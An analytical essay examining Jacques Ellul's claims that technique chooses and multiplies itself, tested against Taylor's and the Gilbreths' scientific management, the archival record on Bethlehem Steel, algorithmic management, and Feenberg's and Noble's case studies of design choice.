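# Self-augmentation and the automatism of technical choice

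## Ellul's claim that technique chooses and multiplies itself

The French law professor and sociologist Jacques Ellul made two claims about how technology develops, which he set out in 1954 and revised in 1977. The automatism of technical choice is the claim that the most efficient available method for a task prevails without people choosing it; they only register the result. Self-augmentation is the claim that technique grows as if by an inner force, through everyone's small contributions and without anyone's decisive intention. If Ellul was right, who approves or opposes a new technology matters much less than people suppose.

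Ellul (1912–1994) lived in Bordeaux for almost all his life and taught the history and sociology of institutions at its university from 1944 to 1980. Karl Marx influenced his sociology more than any other writer did, though Ellul rejected communism and was a committed Protestant. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, French readers paid almost no attention to *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* when it came out in 1954. The novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research center, and an English translation followed in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Ellul returned to the subject in *Le Système technicien* (1977), translated in 1980 as *The Technological System*.

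### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul's argument depends on an unusually wide definition of technique. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954) defines it as the totality of methods that people have arrived at rationally and that have "absolute efficiency (for a given stage of development)" in every field of human activity. Machines are one part of technique, and in Ellul's view no longer the most important part. It also includes office organization, economic planning, vocational guidance, propaganda, the best way to shave and the plan for the Normandy landings.

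People have always had methods, so Ellul separated the technical operation, which is any act carried out by a method to reach an end, from the newer technical phenomenon, which begins when people reason about their methods and become conscious of the gains. A swordsmith in Bechuanaland (now Botswana) who makes a good blade by habit performs a technical operation. The anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan's work tabulating the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows using modern weapons science belongs to the technical phenomenon. People who reason this way first multiply their methods, because tradition no longer tells them what to try, then compare the results and keep only one method. A specialist makes the comparison by calculation, and Ellul held that the specialist now looks for the best method possible, not just the best of those in use.

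If a method counts as technique only when it is the most efficient one available, then technique is efficient by definition. But the definition leaves open whether people actually adopt the most efficient method whenever there is one, and whether they have any say in the matter. Ellul's two claims address these questions. One early reviewer, a sociologist quoted in The New Atlantis, therefore went too far in thinking the whole thesis impossible to falsify because it was largely true by definition.

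### Automatism in the book of 1954

Ellul began with "the one best way", the slogan of Frederick Taylor and Frank Gilbreth's scientific management. He described two aspects of automatism, the first concerning choices between technical methods and the second concerning what happens when those methods come into contact with ways of life that nobody organized for efficiency.

Ellul argued that once someone has measured the results of two technical methods, there is no more choice between them than between three and four. Four is larger, and nobody can change that or be personally exempt from it. He gave the example of an operation that surgeons could not perform before but can now, which "is not an object of choice. It simply is." He described the human being in this process as a device for recording the results of various techniques, and added that a machine could do the same job.

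The comparison with arithmetic proves less than Ellul wanted. People can't choose whether to believe that four is larger than three, but adopting a method is an action. A patient can know that an operation is feasible and has the best survival figures of any treatment, and still decline it. Ellul therefore needs a further premise, that people will always act on such rankings. He supported it by arguing that modern people will question anything, including God, before they question technical progress. For example, a union leader who says that productivity is a social scourge during a recession meets a storm of condemnation, because he has put a personal judgment ahead of the rule that people must produce whatever they can. This premise is an empirical generalization about attitudes. It may well be true of many people in 1954, but it lacks the necessity of arithmetic.

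Ellul knew of cases that looked like free choices against efficiency. Industrialists who had concentrated their plants as far as they could began to disperse them. Managers gave up systems with very high output for others that produced less per head but more steadily. He replied that these people had analyzed the results more thoroughly and found the old method less efficient from another point of view. This may be correct about the factories, but using it as a general reply weakens his claim considerably, since one can describe almost any decision as efficient by choosing the point of view afterwards.

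Ellul had more trouble with business. Following the economist Thorstein Veblen, he reported that firms bought the patents on new machines and never built them, because they had not yet paid off the old ones. Sometimes a buyer acquired machines already in operation and destroyed them, as happened with England's largest glass factory in 1933. Such owners knew of a more efficient method and kept it out of use. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of Ellul's sociology, takes the passage to show that social structures can inhibit automatism. Ellul took it as confirmation, arguing that capitalism stood in the way of automatism and that automatism would crush it. That turns a claim about how people choose into a forecast about which obstacles will last, and capitalism still exists more than seventy years later.

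The other aspect of automatism, Ellul wrote, is that technical activity eliminates any spontaneous, traditional or personal activity it meets, or turns it into something technical. This does not depend on anyone comparing two methods. His example was politics, which used to be an art that relied on finesse and sometimes on genius. Lenin then worked out a method by which even a mediocre politician could hold a coherent line and avert catastrophe, and the gifted amateur has no defense against it. A person or group may keep to traditional or moral means and lose to rivals who have technique, or may adopt technique and win, "but only by submitting irreparably to technical slavery." The people involved need not merely record which method works better, since they may understand both options clearly and hate them both.

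### Self-augmentation

Self-augmentation is the growth of technique as a whole, whereas automatism concerns the choice among methods. Ellul again began with people's attitudes. He held that people in every trade now try to improve the way they work, including the factory worker whom management asks to look for flaws in his machine and put his ideas in a suggestion box. Small improvements accumulate until a large advance requires very little from the person who makes it. At that stage, Ellul thought, one could almost say that whoever attacked the problem would solve it. The inventor a machine is named after has mostly assembled what already existed. The standard example is the steam engine, which developed through a long series of small alterations.

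Ellul stated the result as two laws: technical progress within a civilization is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically, not arithmetically. It also grows because, in his view, most of the problems technique creates can be solved only by more technique. For example, households fitted garbage-disposal units to their kitchen sinks, the waste polluted the rivers, and engineers then had to find a way to oxygenate the water so that bacteria could break the waste down.

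Ellul himself raised the obvious objection by asking how technique can augment itself if thousands of technicians do the work. He answered that technique also grows in ways that nobody calculates, desires or chooses. Specialists devised operational research, for example, to help with certain military decisions, but its methods turned out to suit decisions of every kind and spread far beyond what their inventors intended. This is a reasonable answer, but it differs from his claim about surgery, where the surgeon supposedly makes no choice. The inventors of operational research plainly did make a choice, though they did not choose how widely their methods would spread.

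### The revision of 1977

In his foreword to the 1964 English edition, Ellul tried to keep readers from taking this for fatalism. He said his account was only probable and that events might prove it false. He was describing collective mechanisms; individuals do make decisions, but these are not visible at that level of analysis. He named three things that could upset the forecast: a general war, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat to their personal and spiritual life and determined to assert their freedom. Yet some of his most absolute wording dates from the same years. *Jacques Ellul on Adaptation of Human Beings to the Technical Milieu* (The Frailest Thing, 2017) quotes an essay from the early 1960s in which he describes technique as "self-determining in a closed circle" and independent of all human intervention.

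Ellul is more careful in his 1977 book. He writes that everything occurs "as if" the technological system were growing by an internal force "without decisive human intervention", and immediately grants that people do intervene. But he argues that whatever they do ends up contributing to the growth, whether or not they mean it to. He also defended making technology the subject of active verbs. When he writes that technology raises a problem and technology responds, he means that technicians pose the problem and other technicians answer it. He wrote this way because he thought their role and training determined them so completely that they were mouthpieces for technology.

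Automatism changed more than self-augmentation did. Ellul now allowed it "a large measure of indetermination". People first choose among several possibilities, and a sifting follows in which some choices meet technical requirements and others fail. His example is nuclear power. The United States chose enriched uranium, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for a bomb. After much testing and spending, he wrote, they had to acknowledge that only enriched uranium was suitable for producing electricity. The claim here is about where the process ends up, so it allows for years in which governments act on military or national motives and make expensive mistakes. But Ellul did not withdraw the older claim. The same chapter repeats, almost word for word, the comparison with three and four and the description of the human being as a recording device.

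Once a method has been selected, its surroundings have to adapt to it. In 1950 container ships were rare; by 1968 the container terminal at Port Elizabeth covered twenty-one hectares, with parking for 3,500 cars and eight more hectares to store the containers. Ellul's other example is French television. France alone had adopted a picture of 819 lines, in 1947, and had to give it up for the common standard of 625 lines in order to move to color, regardless of what the owners of old sets wanted. Ellul presents this as a fine case of automatism. But it conflicts with his argument from arithmetic, because France gave up the larger number of lines, and so the finer picture, for the standard that other countries used.

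Ellul also conceded that large firms had sometimes fitted the computer to their antiquated structures instead of reforming those structures to suit the computer, and that it can be easier to alter a machine than to alter customs. He added that his argument about adaptation described "not so much what happens in reality as what the average Western man desires". People expect institutions to adjust to new technology and take offense when they do not. This claim about public opinion is much more modest than the claim that institutions do adjust.

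In 1977 Ellul still held that a person makes the choice, but he thought the choice "vitiated at the base". The political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel had insisted that every technological development originates in a decision. Ellul agreed, but replied that technology has already formed the person who decides and fixed the options in front of them. He pointed to the American plans for space research after the Apollo program, drawn up when politicians had slowed the space effort in 1970. The planners reconsidered everything except whether to continue. He also wrote that when road builders weigh trees against the speed of cars, they choose speed without deliberating. The space planners are the better example because they deliberated at length within a limit they did not examine. But their agency existed to explore space, so one would hardly expect them to examine that limit, and Congress, which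 had cut the money, evidently did.

Ellul's most useful comparison is with a market. Nobody wants to create the market, he wrote. It results from many separate offers, needs and business policies with no common plan, yet it is a reality with its own laws. Once it exists, people create bodies to mediate and regulate it. He thought organized research and development plays the same role for technique. Governments and firms fund it and believe they are steering, but in his view they are serving a growth that none of them started.

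### Three meanings of "without decision"

The New Atlantis considers the 1954 book's most serious weakness to be that it is hard to tell whether Ellul is reporting facts or drawing out the logic of an idea. A related problem in both books is that "without decision" can mean that nobody decides, that people decide but could not decide otherwise, or that people decide but nobody decides the combined result. Ellul switches between these meanings without saying so, and they need quite different evidence.

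Taken literally, the recording device metaphor implies that nobody decides. A single episode would refute this if identifiable people had more than one workable method, deliberated, and picked one, and if later events depended on their choice. Ellul's own example of reactors fits that description for as long as France and Britain kept to natural uranium. So does much state-sponsored invention. *Technique and Control* notes that Ellul tends to play down the role of governments and firms, and that Allied military needs, above all accurate ballistic calculations for artillery, drove the early development of the computer. Somebody ordered those machines for a purpose, so "nobody decides" is false as a universal claim. The choices that Ellul granted in 1977 are enough to refute it, although he restated it in the same chapter.

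The claim that people decide but could not decide otherwise is harder to refute, because evidence that they deliberated, as the space planners did, does not count against it. The claim would be weakened if people with the same options and information chose differently and kept to their choices, or if a group rejected a method it knew to be more efficient, for reasons unrelated to efficiency, and survived without reversing its decision. The observer has to fix the measure of efficiency before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, the observer can reinterpret any refusal as a subtler kind of efficiency, as happened with the dispersed factories.

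The supersonic airliner that the United States gave up is a possible counterexample. Ellul accepted it as a real renunciation but said that such cases are historically very rare. This changed his claim from one about necessity to one about frequency, which a single counterexample cannot overturn. Counting cases is the right way to test the new claim, but the record is lopsided because most methods that people considered and dropped have left very little evidence, while the methods they adopted have left factories and manuals.

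The claim that nobody decides the total is compatible with all the freedom that the other two claims deny. If the market comparison is taken literally, each engineer and each buyer may choose freely, and the sum of their choices may still be something that none of them intended. The political theorist Langdon Winner held a similar view. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, a set of university course notes, summarizes it as the view that people may control individual developments but not innovation as a whole. Evidence for this view has little bearing on individual freedom. For example, showing that nobody planned a society built around the car does not show that a particular buyer in 1910 had to give up his horse.

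A counterexample to Ellul's claim would be a government, a firm or an agreement among states that set a direction or a ceiling for a whole field in advance and then achieved it. Ellul considered two possible cases. When American research budgets stagnated and then fell from about 1966, he answered that growth which halts in one domain resumes, after a delay, in another. This answer is testable only if one says beforehand how long the delay may last and which domains count. Ellul specified neither, so no budget cut could count against his claim. He also discussed a proposal to program technology and the economy together as a whole. He wrote that once such a program existed, one could say that the phase of self-augmentation was over, but that he did not believe it, because the forces that drive the system would remain outside the program.

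The comparison with the market gives some reason to doubt that last step. No legislature designed the grain trade, yet legislatures have taxed it, capped its prices and at times closed it, with effects they intended and many they did not. Ellul's account of how a total arose without anyone willing it does not settle whether anyone can now change it.

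## The one best way in scientific management

The American engineers behind "the one best way" believed that measurement could identify the best method for any task. Frederick Taylor (1856–1915) began timing work with a stopwatch in the 1880s, as a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. Frank Gilbreth (1868–1924), a building contractor, and his wife Lillian (1878–1972), a psychologist, studied workers' motions. If measurement really singles out one method, Ellul has some reason to say that nobody chooses it, but somebody does choose if the result depends on decisions that the person timing the work makes along the way.

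### Time study

Taylor's interest in timing work grew out of a dispute over how fast machinists should work. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he recalled that the machinists at Midvale had agreed among themselves to limit output to about a third of a good day's work. He fought them for about three years with pay cuts and dismissals, but admitted to friends among them that he would have resisted too in their place, because the company's piece work made them work harder for the same money. He decided that managers had to find out for themselves how long a job should take.

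His earlier book, *Shop Management* (1903), explains the procedure. The observer divides a job into small elements. For a man moving earth in a wheelbarrow, these include filling the barrow, wheeling it full, dumping it and returning with it empty. The observer times each element many times, preferably on several men, and averages the readings. He then compares the sum of the elements with the time the whole job took, and the difference is the share of the day that went to rest and unavoidable delay. In the wheelbarrow example it was about 27%. If the elements take t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ minutes, and a fraction P of the working day goes to rest and delay, the standard time is

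T = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / (1 − P)

Ten minutes of net work therefore becomes a standard of 13.7 minutes when P is 27%, and 16.7 minutes when P is 40%.

Taylor also wanted to improve the method he was timing. He advised studying ten or fifteen especially skilled men, if possible from different firms, and picking out the quickest way anyone performed each element. The observer would then drop the useless motions and join the quickest ones into a single series, which management would teach to everyone. This assumes that the fastest individual motions also make the fastest series. Frank Gilbreth saw that this may not hold, because the direction of one motion affects how long the next one takes. He compared a good worker to a billiard player who plays for position.

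Finally, the manager sets a daily task and a rate of pay. Taylor preferred to time only "first-class" men working at their best, and he usually set a task that such a man could finish only by doing his best. Workers who finished earned 30% to 100% more than ordinary wages.

### Pig iron and shovels

Taylor's most famous case comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, where a gang of about 75 men loaded pig iron onto railroad cars. Each man picked up a bar weighing about 92 pounds, carried it up a plank and dropped it in the car. The men averaged 12½ long tons a day, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47½. He chose a man he called Schmidt, and another man stood over him with a watch, telling him when to lift and when to sit down. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day and almost never fell short in the next three years. His pay rose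 from $1.15 a day to $1.85.

The rest periods were supposed to be the scientific part. Taylor's assistants had run three series of experiments and found no relation between the mechanical work a man does and how tired he gets. Taylor remained "quite as firmly convinced as ever" that a law existed, and gave the data to Carl Barth, the best mathematician in his group. Barth concluded that fatigue depended on time under load. A first-class man handling 92-pound bars could be under load for 43% of the day and had to be free of it for the rest. With half-bars, he could be under load for 58%.

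Many readers doubted the 47½ tons, so Taylor added a long footnote of arithmetic. The daily load is 1,156 bars. If a man is under load for 42% of a ten-hour day (the figure in the footnote is 42, not 43), he has about 0.22 minutes for each bar, which is the time Taylor allowed for walking the average distance of 36 feet. Taylor invited skeptics to check that these figures agreed. They do, but they would also agree if someone had started from a target of 47½ tons and worked backward to the resting time.

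The shoveling study was a better experiment. Taylor's assistants paid a few first-class shovelers extra, varied the load on the shovel and recorded the day's tonnage over several weeks. Output peaked at a load of about 21 pounds and was lower at 18 and 24. The men at Bethlehem had brought their own shovels, so the same man might lift 30 pounds of ore at a time and later less than 4 pounds of slippery rice coal. The company now supplied eight to ten kinds of shovel, each suited to a particular material. The 21-pound load maximized daily tonnage for strong men on extra pay, but Taylor did not report what load suited an average man.

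### Motion study

The Gilbreths thought stop watches were used too early in the study of work. They wrote in *Applied Motion Study* (1917) that motion study determines the path a motion should follow, and time study then determines how fast to make it and how much rest it requires. In *Motion Study* (1911), Frank Gilbreth listed 42 variables that affect a job, including the worker's size and training, the lighting, the tools, and the length and direction of each movement.

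Frank Gilbreth started with bricklaying. Bricklayers stooped for every brick, so about a thousand times a day a man lowered and raised 150 pounds of body weight to lift 5 pounds of brick. Gilbreth designed a scaffold that kept the bricks and mortar at a convenient height. A laborer sorted the bricks beforehand and set them best edge up, and the mortar was mixed so that the bricklayer could press a brick into place without tapping it. According to Taylor, this reduced the motions for each brick from eighteen to five. On one factory wall, Gilbreth's men laid 350 bricks an hour each, against 120 by the usual methods of the district. But Gilbreth had selected these men, and he dropped those who failed to learn.

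Gilbreth insisted that a worker could never find the best method alone, partly because nobody can work and time himself at once. His own book contains a counterexample. In the introduction, the magazine editor Robert Kent describes a young woman in his office who, while he was on vacation, worked out how to stamp more than a hundred envelopes a minute.

Trade unions objected that time study was only a way to make people work faster. Gilbreth responded by using a film camera. Price (1989) explains in *Frank and Lillian Gilbreth and the Manufacture and Marketing of Motion Study* that he filmed workers in front of a grid with a clock in view, which let him time their motions to a thousandth of a second. Filming removes errors in reading a watch, but it can't establish how fast a person ought to work all year.

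The early results were also weaker than Gilbreth claimed. At the New England Butt Company, which made braiding machines, he said film study had raised each assembler's output from 11 or 12 machines a day to 60. Price found that Gilbreth had made the most important changes by ordinary observation, before his film laboratory was ready, and that output per assembler rose because other workers took over the slow parts of the job. The factory was so dark that Gilbreth relied almost entirely on a stop watch to set piece rates. He later attacked stop-watch study in a bitter debate before the Taylor Society but persuaded none of the method's defenders, so the proponents of scientific management still had not agreed on one best way to measure work.

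### What the archives show about Bethlehem

In 1974 the management scholars Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared Taylor's pig-iron story with the original report on the work, written in June 1899 by two Bethlehem men, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle. Schmidt was a real laborer named Henry Noll, but the 47½ tons came from a trial with an allowance for rest, not from a law of fatigue. According to Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, on March 13, 1899, Gillespie and Wolle had ten men whom they considered fast load iron as quickly as they could. That pace came to more than 75 tons a day. They knew nobody could keep it up, so they took off 40% for rest, which leaves 45 tons.

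The figure of 75 tons came from timing the work, but the 40% cut was based on two men's sense of what was reasonable, not on any measurement. A cut of 55% would have given a task of 34 tons, and a cut of 30% a task of more than 52.

Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, returned to the primary sources and again found the anecdote erroneous. According to a *Letter to the Editor* on the writing of Taylor's book, some of the embellishment came from a collaborator, who took the pig-iron and shoveling stories from talks that Taylor gave at his house and added color as a reporter might. These findings remove the best-known case in which measurement was supposed to have found the proper task, though they do not prove that strong men could not load 45 tons in a day.

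### Where judgment entered

Taylor's own books describe several more of these decisions. He wrote that only about one man in eight in the Bethlehem gang was physically able to load 47½ tons, so the standard would have been much lower if he had timed the other seven. In *Shop Management* he advised setting the task largely according to the local labor market. In Philadelphia, where good workers were plentiful, a manager should aim for the highest standard, while in a small country town it might be wise to aim lower. The standard could therefore differ between the two places even if the job and the motions were the same.

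Taylor set pay separately from the stop-watch measurements. The rate of 3.9 cents a ton is $1.85 divided by 47½ tons, and he chose $1.85 because it was 60% above the going wage. He claimed to have learned from experiments that men who got much more than that became shiftless, and that "it does not do for most men to get rich too fast." At the old cost of 9.2 cents a ton, 47½ tons would have cost the company $4.37. The loader's raise was about a fifth of the difference between that sum and his old wage.

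Gilbreth's rankings also depended on whose effort he counted. He advised having the "low-priced man," rather than the bricklayer, do as much of the walking and reaching as possible. This saves money if a laborer's time is cheap. But the figure of 350 bricks an hour counts only bricklayers, not the laborers who sorted the bricks and adjusted the scaffold.

Workers fought these decisions. Bricklayers went on strike twice at Gilbreth's sites. In August 1911 the molders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory near Boston, walked out after one of them refused to work under a stop watch and lost his job. A House of Representatives committee held hearings, where Taylor testified that scientific management was a "mental revolution" in workers' and managers' attitudes and that the stop watch was only one of its tools. The committee recommended no law, but in 1915 Congress began attaching a ban on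 stop-watch studies and bonus pay to the arsenals' spending bills, and it kept the ban for more than thirty years.

The ban is a difficulty for Ellul's claim that technical choice is automatic. Army officers had told Congress that Taylor's system was cutting costs at Watertown, but Congress prohibited it for a generation because the workers hated it. But the arsenals had no competitors that could put them out of business, and many private firms adopted time study in the same decades.

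In 1915 Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, led the most thorough outside inquiry, investigating thirty-five shops for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations. He worked with Robert Valentine, a specialist in employment management, and John Frey, a specialist in labor questions. Both signed the conclusions, according to *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a Japanese study of the Hoxie report, which makes the findings harder to dismiss as one side's complaint. The three concluded that time study was far from objective in practice and that its results varied with the judgment of whoever carried it out, on matters such as the choice of worker and the allowance for rest. They also found no shop that fully followed the system as Taylor described it.

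### Whether the measured methods paid

Taylor and the Gilbreths could reply that their methods worked, whatever judgment went into them. Output rose, and so did wages. The best evidence is an episode told by Taylor's associate Henry Gantt in the introduction to *Motion Study*. At an exhibition in London, Gilbreth watched a young woman famous for how fast she put papers on boxes of shoe polish. She took 40 seconds for 24 boxes. He suggested a different arrangement of the work, and she took 26 seconds on her first attempt and 20 on her second. The same person did the same job minutes apart, with fewer motions and, Gantt says, no more effort. Gantt heard the story from the man who had challenged Gilbreth and expected him to fail. It is an anecdote, but it shows an improvement that hardly anyone could object to.

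Shorter hours sometimes helped as well. Taylor reorganized a factory where about 120 women inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings, and cut their day in stages from 10½ hours to 8½ for the same pay. Output rose each time. The women had voted unanimously against the first reduction, so here the manager seems to have known better than they did. He then laid off many of the hardest-working and most trustworthy of them because their reactions were too slow.

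Taylor's largest set of figures covers the laborers in the Bethlehem yard. Under the new plan, tons per man per day rose from 16 to 59, daily earnings rose from $1.15 to $1.88, and the number of laborers fell from between 400 and 600 to about 140. The cost of handling a ton fell from 7.2 cents to 3.3 cents, which Taylor said included the planners, teachers, clerks and tool room. The 3.3 cents is hard to believe, because dividing $1.88 by 59 tons gives 3.2 cents in laborers' wages alone, which leaves about a tenth of a cent a ton for everyone else. Taylor's stated saving of $36,417.69 implies roughly 930,000 tons, so the whole planning organization would have cost about $1,100 a year, or what two laborers earned. Rounding might double that sum, but it would still be far too small. The yard probably saved money, but less than Taylor reported.

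It is also unclear how much of any gain came from timing people. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, examined what firms installed and found only a superficial resemblance to the system in Taylor's books. In Nelson's view, its real use was to coordinate the factory. The Bethlehem yard fits this reading, since the company also introduced suitable shovels, daily written instructions and a telephone system so that men no longer stood waiting for work. Those changes could have raised output a good deal even without a set pace for shoveling.

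### Targets set by software

Software now performs many of the tasks of Taylor's planning room. Algorithmic management means using software to do some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, tracking pace and rating workers. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six member countries. The share of firms using at least one such tool ranged from 40% in Japan to 90% in the United States. Managers often said that the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that accountability was unclear, that they could not follow the software's logic, or that it did not protect workers' health. The survey recorded managers' opinions, so it cannot show whether output or injuries changed. A manager who passes on a target he cannot explain resembles Ellul's recording device, though his firm still chose the software and what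 it would count.

Warehouses are the closest parallel to Bethlehem. The majority staff of a US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's researchers had estimated how many items a worker could pick in a shift before the risk of back injury rose. According to the report, the company considered how a limit would affect customer service and did not adopt one. Amazon rejected the report as selective and out of date. If the account is right, Amazon had found the kind of limit that Taylor sought in his three series of experiments, and its managers still had to decide whether to apply it.

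## Whether efficiency can pick a method before ends are chosen

Efficiency is the value of a process's outputs divided by the value of its inputs, so anyone who calls a method efficient has to decide what to count. When Gilbreth reported 350 bricks an hour, for example, he counted the bricklayers' time but not the laborers'.

Efficiency depends on a choice of ends even when it is measured in physical units. A motor's efficiency is the mechanical work it delivers divided by the electrical energy it draws, which can be calculated without prices. But energy is conserved, so every motor would be 100% efficient if engineers counted all the energy that leaves it, including heat. The figure is lower because they count turning the shaft as output and heat as waste. For an electric heater, they count the heat as output. When a method uses several inputs, someone also has to assign them relative values,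 because an hour of work and a unit of electricity otherwise have no common measure.

### Dominated methods and trade-offs

Suppose a factory can make a unit of its product by three methods, and labor costs 20 an hour. The last three columns give the cost per unit at different energy prices.

| Method | Labor (hours) | Energy (MWh) | Energy at 30 | Energy at 40 | Energy at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
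| A | 10 | 2 | 260 | 280 | 320 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 240 | 280 | 360 |
| C | 11 | 5 | 370 | 420 | 520 |

Method C is dominated, meaning it takes more labor and more energy than A or B for the same result. It costs more at any positive prices, so a manager can reject it knowing only that labor and energy cost money. Ellul's comparison with three and four fits this case.

Engineers can't choose between methods A and B from measurements of labor and energy alone, however accurate, because the choice also depends on prices. Method A takes ten hours of labor and two megawatt-hours of energy, while B takes six hours and four megawatt-hours. If the wage is w and the energy price is e, A costs 10w + 2e and B costs 6w + 4e, so B is cheaper whenever e is less than 2w. Two factories with the same machines, both paying 30 for energy, should therefore choose differently if their wages are 20 and 10. B is cheaper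 for the first, where the methods tie at an energy price of 40, and A is cheaper for the second, where they tie at 20.

Prices can be used to compare only those effects of A and B that have prices. Suppose B injures three workers for every 10,000 units made, and A injures one. When energy costs 30, B saves 200,000 over those 10,000 units but injures two more workers, so it is the better method only if avoiding an injury is worth less than 100,000. Courts and insurers put figures on injuries, but somebody has to judge what those figures should be, and a manager who leaves injuries out of the calculation has valued them at zero.

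C is always the wrong choice when only labor and energy count. But if injuries also counted and C caused none, it would no longer be dominated. With energy at 30, it would be the best of the three for anyone who valued avoiding an injury at more than 1.1 million. Whether a method is dominated therefore depends on what counts, which measurement doesn't determine.

*Marx and the Machine* (1984), by the sociologist of technology Donald MacKenzie, retells a case from Langdon Winner. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II wanted to break the iron molders' union, so he installed pneumatic molding machines in his Chicago farm-machinery plant and had unskilled men operate them. The castings were worse than before and cost more, so the new method was inferior by ordinary standards. The firm abandoned it after three years, by which time McCormick had broken the union.

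### Ellul's other point of view

The managers who gave up very high output for steadier output were, in Ellul's account, judging efficiency "from another point of view". They faced a trade-off much like the one between A and B. But Ellul's claim that such cases are "always a question of the improvement of the method in itself" is wrong for A and B. If energy rises from 30 to 60 and the factory changes from B to A, neither method has improved, because each needs exactly the hours and energy it needed before.

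Choosing the point of view afterwards would also make his claim true by definition. If a factory at the 20 wage uses A, an observer can infer that its managers value a megawatt-hour at more than 40, and if it uses B, at less than 40. Either choice looks efficient, and only the use of C would count against the claim. An observer who may also consider injuries or the strength of a union can explain C as well.

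Ellul didn't go that far. When firms bought better machines and scrapped them, he could have called this efficient from the point of view of profit, but he complained that capitalism subordinated technique to other ends. He evidently counted steady output as a technical consideration and profit as a non-technical one. This gives his claim some content, because the scrapped machines are evidence against it, but he gave no rule for deciding which points of view count as technical.

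The closest he came was to say that yield is what most interests modern people. But yield has to be measured per unit of some input, and method B yields more per hour of labor while method A yields more per megawatt-hour.

Ellul's argument is stronger when he claims that one method achieves the same result with fewer resources, as he did for Lenin's technique of politics. The older politics would then be a dominated method, and nobody would need to weigh one resource against another to reject it. This argument depends on the results being the same. A one-party state and an elected government may both hold a coherent line and avert catastrophe, but they differ greatly in how they help and harm the people they govern.

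### Feenberg on boilers and bicycles

Engineers seldom find one design that is better than all the others in every respect. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argued in *Democratic Rationalization*, a later version of his 1992 essay *Subversive Rationalization*, that technical criteria alone don't determine a design. A problem usually has several workable solutions, and social groups make the final choice among them. People also redefine the problem while solving it. Feenberg thought Ellul had mistaken the particular technologies of the modern West for technology in general.

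One of his examples, taken from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, is the early bicycle. Sportsmen rode a fast, unstable machine with a high front wheel. The "safety" bicycle, with two equal wheels, better suited people who wanted transportation. The two designs shared the market for years. The high wheel met a different need, though in hindsight it looks like a clumsy stage on the way to the modern bicycle.

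The bicycle also gives Ellul some support. Around 1890, safety bicycles with air-filled tires began to beat high-wheelers in races, so sportsmen lost their main reason for accepting the danger of high-wheelers. Where two designs once involved a trade-off, later improvements can make one better in nearly every respect, although which design gets those improvements may depend on an early lead.

Feenberg's account of steamboat boilers is better evidence, because the whole dispute was over how to weigh safety against cost. Boilers on American steamboats often burst when they were old or the crew pushed them too hard. Philadelphia consulted experts about safer designs in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in that city, gave Congress detailed recommendations. Owners objected to the cost and pointed out that more and more people were traveling by steamboat despite the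 danger. Congress passed an effective law only in 1852, after about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents since the first inquiry. The law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, and the accident rate fell sharply. From 1837 to 1852, Congress had the engineering advice but had not decided how much cost to impose for the sake of safety.

Feenberg argued that once such a standard is settled, it becomes part of what people mean by a boiler. He called this the technical code. Firms then look for the cheapest way to meet the required thickness and no longer consider a cheaper, more dangerous boiler.

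Feenberg also claimed that the decision about boilers was ultimately not a trade-off, which is harder to accept. A thicker wall still takes more iron, and the extra cost remains even when the law forbids the cheaper design. He allowed that new standards can cost something at first, but expected better designs to remove most of the conflict later. His example was child labor. In 1844 English factory owners argued that it was inefficient to use adults for work that children did as well or better, and their spokesman in Parliament called shorter hours for women and children "fatal" to competition with foreign manufacturers. Parliament restricted the work anyway, and industry survived. The owners' prediction was wrong, but the survival of industry as a whole doesn't show that the change cost nothing.

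### Numerical control and record-playback

In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) set out to show in detail how people with power choose among workable designs. He examined the automation of machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers developed two approaches to building a machine tool that would run automatically but could still change easily from one part to another.

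With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its motions on tape. The machine then played back the tape to make more parts. Noble compared this to the player pianos that reproduced a pianist's performance. With numerical control, a programmer in an office used the blueprint to write instructions for every motion, much as people punched cards for the Jacquard loom. Both approaches reduced the need for skilled labor, but record-playback still needed a skilled machinist for every new part, and numerical control was meant to do without one.

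Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. Their system reproduced motions to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the commercial template-tracing machines of the time, and needed no computer or programmers. Noble estimated that human machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking jobs. Yet according to Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, GE made no effort to sell the system after it accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment in 1949. The Air Force was paying for numerical control, and a summary of Noble's earlier essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design*, puts the military's spending on development alone at $62 million.

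Noble thought managers disliked record-playback mainly because it left machinists in charge of production. A strike in 1946 had closed all of GE's plants, and the company had lost. Bethlehem Steel asked GE to automate the grinding of steel rolls because the operators were limiting output to a fixed number of rolls a day. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output and that numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

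In the earlier example, control of the shop floor also has no market price. It differs from injuries because the people involved disagree about whether more of it is good. A manager might pay for a machine that takes control away from machinists, and the machinists might give up some wages to keep that control. Both sides could agree on every measurement and still rank the machines in opposite order. This is why Noble asks "Best for whom?" when a technology is said to be the best.

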